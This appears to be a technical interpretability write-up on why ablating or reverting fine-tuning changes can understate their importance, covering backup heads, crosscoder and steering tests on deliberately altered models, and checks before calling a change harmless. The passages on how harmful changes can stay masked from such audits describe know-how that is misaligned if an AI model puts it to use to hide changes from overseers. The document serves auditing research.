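Conditional co-ablation has a smaller advantage when the redundant parts are already active. In the eight models that had lost their strongest induction heads, removing ten more heads chosen by this method made the total loss 1.9 to 22.5 times as large as removing ten more at random. The average ratio was 6.7 with each model family counted equally, but about 3.6 without one Qwen model. AtP*, which scores heads in the intact model, averaged 6.9. Conditional co-ablation may not be needed to find several heads that are already doing the same work.

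An earlier version of the paper also used the method to decide which heads to prune. Ordinary pruning scores every head once, so two heads that compensate for each other's removal can both score low and both be removed. The researchers instead rescored the remaining heads after each removal, so the second head's score could rise once the first was gone. With half of GPT-2 small's heads removed, the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) was 80.6, compared with 112.6 when the same score was computed only once and 201.4 for a gradient-based method.

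The latest version leaves this experiment out, so its figures deserve less weight than the others. They also don't show what caused the improvement. Measuring again would help if backups had become important, but it would also help if the damage had made other heads more important in general.

### Further training

In these experiments, nobody trained the model further after removing or compressing its parts. Further training could make a masked component matter in another way, because it would change the weights. It might strengthen a backup until it performs the missing part's function, or rebuild that function from components that weren't previously involved in it.

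If the ability returns after more training, that shows only that the model could learn it. To test whether a hidden part helped, an investigator could remove the primary heads from two copies of a model. She would then remove the known backups from one copy and remove unrelated heads from the other, choosing heads whose removal causes a similar loss. If the copy without the backups took longer to recover under the same training, the backups probably sped up the other copy's recovery. She would also need to ablate the suspected parts in the recovered model, since training may have moved the function elsewhere.

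There is more direct evidence that the amount of compensation can change during training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* found that one name mover's self-repair grew. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* measured copy suppression at several points in the original training of four Pythia models, and found that it strengthened in some periods and levelled off or declined after an earlier rise in others. These measurements don't show a model rebuilding a function it has lost. But if further training weakened the suppression in a similar way, removing a retrieval head could lower the margin more than before, even if the head hadn't changed.

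## Judging changes made by fine-tuning

An analyst who has a model from before and after fine-tuning can test a changed component by reversion, which means restoring its old weights and leaving the rest of the fine-tuned model as it is. Reversion removes only what fine-tuning did to the component, while zeroing the component also removes what it did before. Suppose a head contributed 0.50 logits to the right answer in the old model and contributes 0.55 in the new one. If its input has stayed the same and nothing else responds, reverting the head lowers the logit by 0.05, while zeroing it lowers the logit by 0.55.

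Compensation can also mislead a researcher who restores a component's original output to undo a change made by fine-tuning. Later components can respond to the restored output just as they respond to an ablation, and fine-tuning may have adjusted them to suit the change she is undoing.

### Two time scales of compensation

Backup heads, weakened suppression and rescaling all compensate for a missing component within a single pass through the network, with the weights fixed, and they stop compensating when someone restores the component. Training can also compensate, but more slowly. When gradient descent changes one component, it also adjusts others to keep the model's errors low, and those adjustments stay in the weights when the analyst reverts only the first component.

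*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience that separates the two time scales. When experimenters suddenly silence a song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the bird sings badly for a while and then recovers because the rest of its brain has time to adjust. Sudden silencing overstates how much singing depends on the region, because it also disrupts the circuits downstream.

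Ablation and reversion both resemble the sudden silencing, because the remaining weights were trained alongside the component that the analyst removes or reverts. To imitate the lesion, the analyst would have to revert the component, hold it fixed and fine-tune the rest of the model again. If the model still learned the new behaviour, it could learn it without a change to that component. But the released model might still depend on the change, since its other weights will not adjust when the change is undone.

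The sudden test overstated a region's importance in the finches, while ablation understated a part's importance in most of the language-model experiments. A fine-tuned model can show both errors. Suppose fine-tuning makes one change that raises the logit of an unwanted token by 1 and another that lowers it by 1. Reverting the first lowers the logit by 1, reverting the second raises it by 1, and reverting both has no effect. Each change looks important alone, although together they leave the logit where it was before fine-tuning. Learned compensation like this produces large separate effects that cancel, whereas compensation by a backup produces small separate effects and a large joint one.

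Training can also change how well a model compensates while it runs, as it did for the loss of name mover 9.9. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* suggests that dropout and the strengthening circuit added backup name movers over time, but leaves this for further work. The paper measured how the model compensates for losing the whole head, which already moved names before fine-tuning. This does not show how the model would compensate for losing only what fine-tuning added to the head.

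### When components exchange roles

A model's behaviour can stay the same during training while the components that produce it change. Hu and colleagues cite Tigges et al. (2024) and Merullo et al. (2024) as evidence that a circuit's algorithm stays relatively consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, even when different components implement it.

If fine-tuning moves a function from one head to another, it would confuse an analyst who compares the two models one component at a time. Suppose head P supplies a name in the old model, contributing 1 logit, and head Q contributes nothing. After fine-tuning, Q contributes the 1 logit and P contributes nothing, so the two models behave identically. If the analyst reverts only Q, neither head supplies the name and the margin falls by 1, so she might conclude that fine-tuning created the ability in Q. If she reverts only P, both heads supply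 the name. To see that the old model already had the ability, she would have to check the old model's answers or revert both heads together.

The cited studies concern circuits during training in general. Components have less opportunity to exchange roles during a short fine-tuning run, and Kassem and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning mostly adjusted existing circuits.

Experiments on songbirds are another reason not to read a lasting internal difference as a change in behaviour. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted a large fraction of the inhibitory neurons in one of the circuits that control song. The birds' song deteriorated for 30 to 90 days and then returned almost to the original. Some of the circuit's activity never returned to normal. Individual neurons fired less while the birds were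 in the dark, and the circuit produced stronger rhythmic activity in one frequency band. Someone who compared the birds' brains before and after would find clear differences, but couldn't tell from the recovered song alone whether those differences helped the recovery or were side effects of the damage.

### How a crosscoder finds a change

The analyst needs candidates to revert or delete, and she can take them from a crosscoder's shared dictionary. On any given text, each entry has the same strength in both models, and only its direction and length differ.

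Minder and colleagues turn the two lengths into one number. If c is the length in the chat model and b the length in the base model,

relative difference = ½ × (1 + (c − b) / the larger of c and b)

The score is 0.5 when the chat and base directions have equal length, and 1 when the base direction has zero length. An entry counts as "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9. For example, an entry with a chat direction of length 1.0 and a base direction of length 0.1 scores 0.95.

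The standard crosscoder's penalty on length can push a weak base direction to zero. The crosscoder can also miss a concept the base model has by describing it there with a combination of other entries. To catch both errors, Minder and colleagues find the multiple of an entry's chat direction that best fits each model's activations. If the multiple for the base model is close to zero, the entry is probably specific to the chat model. If it is as large as the multiple for the chat model, both models have the entry. By this test, most of the 3,176 chat-only entries from the standard crosscoder were not specific to the chat model. A version that keeps only the most active entries, without penalising length, mostly avoided the problem.

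They then tested whether the entries affect the output. They took the base model's activations at a middle layer, added a set of chat-specific entries, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. They judged how much those entries mattered by how close the output came to the chat model's ordinary output, measured by KL divergence. Near the start of the answer, the higher-scoring half of the entries closed 50 per cent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 per cent.

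This is a restoration test, so it can detect entries that substitute for one another, much as inserting either input of an OR gate restores its output. But it tests about 1,600 entries at a time and removes none of them from the working chat model, so it doesn't show whether the chat model would perform worse without a particular entry.

The crosscoder also doesn't describe all of the activations. Over full responses, restoring the leftover part brought the output slightly closer to the chat model's than restoring the described part did. So when deleting a dictionary entry has no effect, whatever compensates for it may lie outside the dictionary.

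### Adding a direction and taking it away

Delta-Crosscoder trains its dictionary to account for the difference between the base and fine-tuned models' activations, which makes small changes easier to find. Kassem and colleagues tested the resulting directions one at a time by steering, adding a multiple of each direction to the residual stream while the model wrote its answer. They steered both models, using strengths from −200 to 200 and open prompts such as "What's on your mind?".

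The paper lists ablation among its checks, but the results it reports come from adding and subtracting a direction. Subtracting a direction differs from deleting it. If a direction has a strength of 30 on some prompt, deletion brings it to 0, while subtracting 100 brings it to −70. Overshooting can have strange effects. In one variant of the experiment, a model that had learned the false belief that Kansas voters approved an abortion ban repeated the claim even when the researchers subtracted the direction. So the paper can't show whether amplifying a direction and deleting it would lead to the same conclusion.

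Adding a direction to the base model and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model gave consistent results in some cases but not in others. They were consistent for a model that had learned false facts about baking. Its base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. Adding the direction made the base model agree, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model restored the correct answer. In the models with broadly harmful behaviour, adding the main direction to the base model strongly induced harmful answers, but subtracting it from the fine-tuned model had a weaker effect. For the preference for cats, subtracting the direction could remove the preference from the fine-tuned model, but adding it to the base model only produced affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants.

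Kassem and colleagues suggest that the harmful direction mainly amplifies unsafe responses and lacks a matching ability to suppress them. Redundancy is another possible explanation. If fine-tuning made several changes that each support harmful answers, weakening one leaves the others in place. Their test of a larger dictionary fits this explanation. With about 114,000 entries, the crosscoder found roughly six related directions instead of the usual one or two, and steering along each of the six could change the model's behaviour. Deleting one of the six might do very little, so an entry's apparent importance may depend on how finely the dictionary divides the change.

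Amplification can have an effect when deletion does not. Suppose later layers produce a behaviour whenever a signal exceeds 1, and two changed components each supply 1.5. Deleting one leaves a signal of 1.5, so the behaviour continues. Adding 1.5 to the base model, where the signal is 0, starts the behaviour. Amplification also works on prompts that never activate the direction, where there is nothing to delete.

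For the same reason, if amplifying a direction changes the model's output, that doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses the direction. Steering made the base models give harmful answers that they didn't give under ordinary prompting. Their later layers could respond to the direction, but nothing normally activated it strongly enough. To check whether a steering result reflects ordinary use, the analyst can measure how strongly real text activates the direction and steer only within that range.

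### Reverting weights and patching activations

An analyst can return a component to its old state in two ways. She can restore its old weights, or she can use activation patching, which means recording the component's output in the old model and inserting it into a run of the new one. The two methods can give different results.

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyses a related case, in which patching a component and deleting it can give different results. The theory uses an idealised model in which each component adds its own amount to a score, and the sign of the score decides the answer. Patching a component changes the score by the difference between the component's values on two inputs, while deleting it changes the score by its value on the current input alone. Either change can therefore be large when the other is small.

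For example, suppose the score on the current input is −1, and a negative score is correct. Each of several components contributes −0.5 on this input and +1 on another. Patching any one of them with its value from the other input adds 1.5, which raises the score to +0.5 and flips the answer. Deleting any one of them adds only 0.5, which leaves the score at −0.5 and the answer correct. Each component therefore looks decisive when patched but dispensable when deleted. This resembles self-repair, although no component has responded to the loss of another.

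Khemais found a similar disagreement in a small transformer that looked up values in a list. A marker in the prompt told the model whether to take a token literally or decode it first. Patching the output of the first MLP layer flipped the answer on 85 per cent of the pairs tested. When the corresponding part of that layer's weights was deleted, the model still answered correctly on 57 per cent of the prompts that needed decoding.

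The disagreement comes from what the investigator removes and what she puts in its place, not from editing weights in one case and activations in the other. Khemais proves that, for a single component, removing part of its output through the weights or through the activation gives the same result everywhere downstream. In five trained networks, the two methods differed by less than a hundred-thousandth of a logit.

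An analyst comparing two versions of a model needs to distinguish restoring a head's old weights from patching in its output from the old model, because the two usually supply different values. A head with its old weights still reads the fine-tuned model's residual stream, whereas its recorded output was computed from the old model's stream. Suppose fine-tuning changed layer 5, and a head in layer 10 kept its weights but now passes on a new signal from layer 5. Restoring the head's old weights does nothing, because they never changed, but inserting its old output blocks the new signal through that head. Restoring weights therefore tests what fine-tuning did to the head itself, while patching also tests every earlier change that reaches it.

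Khemais's results on patching and deletion hold for a single block of a network in which components add up independently. Real components aren't quite independent. Deleting an attention head, for instance, changes the input of the MLP in the same layer. Khemais derived the size of the resulting error for one such block and measured it in 39 combinations of deletions across the five small networks. The larger the error, the less well the idealised theory predicted the model's answers, with a rank correlation of −0.83. A cutoff that seemed to separate reliable from unreliable predictions in the first 14 combinations failed on the full set, so these results don't give analysts a threshold to use.

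In one of these networks, a larger deletion changed which type of prompt the model failed on. Deleting a single head made the model get 93 per cent of one type of prompt wrong but barely affected the other type. When Khemais also deleted the MLP in the same layer, accuracy on the first type recovered, but the model got 98 per cent of the second type wrong. An analyst who reverts several changes together should therefore record which answers the model gives as well as how many are correct.

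### Two changes that cover for each other

Suppose fine-tuning changed two components, A and B, and the analyst measures the margin between the new model's preferred answer and the alternative.

| Changes reverted | Margin | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0 | 0 |
| A | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| A and B | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The separate losses add up to 0.2 and the joint loss is 1.8, so the interaction is 1.6. Someone who reverted one change at a time would account for only a ninth of their combined effect. Once A has been reverted, reverting B causes a further loss of 1.7, seventeen times the loss it causes in the intact model.

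The table can also be read from the bottom up. With both changes reverted, the margin is 0.2, and restoring either one raises it to 1.9. Each change is nearly sufficient by itself, so reverting only one has little effect and makes that change seem unnecessary.

The analyst can't tell from these four margins how the compensation works. A may contribute 1.7 directly in the intact model while B contributes 0.1, with B rising to 1.7 when A is reverted. Or A and B may each contribute only 0.1 directly and also send a signal to a later component, which adds 1.6 if it receives at least one of the two signals. The rest of the model contributes 0.2 in both cases, so both mechanisms produce the same four margins. The self-repair formula gives −0.1 − (−1.7) = 1.6 for reverting A in the first case, but −0.1 − (−0.1) = 0 in the second, because no later component changed what it contributed. To tell the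 mechanisms apart, the analyst can revert A while holding B at its output from the intact model. The margin then falls to 0.3 under the first mechanism and stays at 1.9 under the second.

Neuroscientists also compare single and joint interventions. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers briefly silenced the movement-planning area in one half of a mouse's brain. The area's activity quickly returned to its normal pattern once the silencing ended, but it did not recover in time when they silenced the area in both halves. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques, gives an example of slower recovery. Two areas of the primate brain can each trigger eye movements. Permanently destroying either one causes only a temporary impairment, while destroying both causes a lasting one.

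*Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) comes closest to testing this pattern on real fine-tuning changes. It studied versions of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, fine-tuned on different image tasks. The paper separated the weight changes in the attention layers' value and output matrices, which determine what the heads copy, from those in the MLP layers, then reverted one group or kept only that group. The table gives the share of the fine-tuning accuracy gain that each group recovered when kept alone.

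| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attention changes kept | MLP changes kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charts | 13.6% | 98.5% | 81% | 99% |
| Flowers | 78.7% | 99.0% | 55% | 86% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 47.0% | 97.7% | 87% | 96% |

On the chart task, reverting either group lowered accuracy by no more than five points, the paper's limit for a small loss. Yet the attention changes alone raised accuracy from 13.6 to 82.2 per cent. An analyst who had only reverted them would have called them unimportant. In two other settings, one with aircraft and one with a smaller network, each group on its own also recovered much of the gain, but reverting it lowered accuracy more.

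The two shares add up to well over 100 per cent on all three tasks, so the groups overlap in what they can do. As with joint ablations, accuracy can exaggerate the overlap. Measuring logit margins for the same four states would settle whether the interaction is real.

This experiment also does not measure self-repair. Measuring it would require reverting a fine-tuning change, comparing the loss with the change's direct effect, and identifying which later components made up the difference. No published study seems to have done this directly. The case that fine-tuning changes can be masked therefore rests on self-repair found in studies that did not compare models, and on results like these, which show that changes overlap but not how the overlap arises.

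### Checks before calling a change harmless

An analyst can call a change harmless only under particular conditions, so she should first write down the prompts and model version her verdict has to cover. The checks below are ordered from least to most effort.

She has to establish that the difference is real and larger than fine-tuning usually produces. Kassem and colleagues ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of a Llama model. Every non-shared entry scored between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means the entry's vectors are equally long in both copies, and none had an effect when they steered with it. This shows that the method didn't invent a change where there was none, but not how many real but unimportant changes a harmless fine-tuning run leaves behind. To measure those, she could fine-tune a second copy on a similar amount of harmless data and use it as a baseline.

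Next she needs prompts on which the old and new weights give different outputs. On these prompts she reverts only the change she is judging, measures the logits, and compares their drop with the change's direct effect. She does this once with the final normalisation free to vary and once with it fixed.

If the loss is small, she puts the change into the old model by itself. This is the same as reverting every other change, so it removes all the substitutes that fine-tuning created. But the change may depend on something else that fine-tuning created, such as an earlier head that supplies its input, and then it will do nothing in the old model.

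To cover that case, she can repeatedly revert a random half of the other changes and measure the candidate's effect each time. If the candidate matters only when a particular substitute is reverted and a particular partner is kept, each trial has a one-in-four chance of creating that situation, and there is about a 6 per cent chance that none of ten trials does. The method works less well when there are more substitutes. If five must all be reverted, the chance per trial is one in 32 even if no partner is needed, and the chance that at least one of ten trials reveals the effect is about 27 per cent.

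Joint reversion has two advantages over the joint ablations in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The analyst doesn't need to know the primary components in advance, because she can look for them among the other changes. Reverting every change also restores the original, working model, whereas ablating more and more components eventually breaks the network. Partly reverted models may still behave oddly, so she should repeat each test with an unrelated change of similar size in place of the candidate.

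| Check | What it rules out | What remains possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the difference with a harmless baseline | An artefact or ordinary training variation | A real change with no effect, or a masked one |
| Find prompts where old and new outputs differ | A test that never used the change | A rarer trigger |
| Revert the change alone and measure logits | A behaviour on these prompts that needs this change | Another part covers for it |
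| Compare the loss with the direct effect | Later components hiding a large direct contribution | An effect that passes only through later components |
| Put the change alone into the old model | A change that can produce the behaviour by itself | A change that needs a partner |
| Revert random groups, with a control | Most combinations of few substitutes and partners | Combinations with many members |
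| Repeat on other inputs and on the compressed model | Masking that ends in those conditions | Conditions nobody tested, including further training |

The self-repair formula can't assess changes that have no direct effect on the logits, so the second and fifth checks matter most for those. None of the checks requires a complete explanation of the component. But reverting fine-tuning changes doesn't remove a substitute that the old model already had. If the candidate resembles a known kind of head, such as a name mover, she should also ablate the existing heads of that kind.

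### Idle differences that are only idle

It would be just as wrong to treat every change without a visible effect as a hidden danger. Tests can never cover all conditions, so an analyst who counted the remaining uncertainty as evidence of risk could never approve a fine-tuned model.

Many apparent changes also turn out to be unimportant, as most of the standard crosscoder's chat-only entries did. Kassem and colleagues studied ten models that researchers had deliberately given an unusual trait. Even in these models, entries outside the small group with the most extreme scores consistently failed to change behaviour.

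Searching through many idle changes produces false alarms by chance. If an analyst tests 1,000 of them, and a harmless change has a 1 per cent chance of looking like part of an interaction, she should expect about ten false alarms. Retesting the flagged changes on fresh prompts will remove most of these. Strong steering can also produce false alarms, because pushing the residual stream far enough in almost any direction may disturb the output. She should therefore compare the result with the effect of a random vector of the same length.

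The suspicion that a change has a hidden effect is better founded when specific evidence supports it. The change may have a large direct effect that doesn't show up in the logits, recover much of the new behaviour when a researcher puts it into the old model, or interact with other changes more strongly than matched controls do. Without any such evidence, it is reasonable to conclude that the change is harmless in the conditions tested.

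Reverting an idle change as a precaution is also risky. In the earlier example, the two changes that cancel each other both look idle on prompts where neither is active. If she reverts only the one that lowers the unwanted token's logit, nothing offsets the other's increase when a user's prompt activates it, and the model becomes more likely to produce the token than either the old model or the fine-tuned one.
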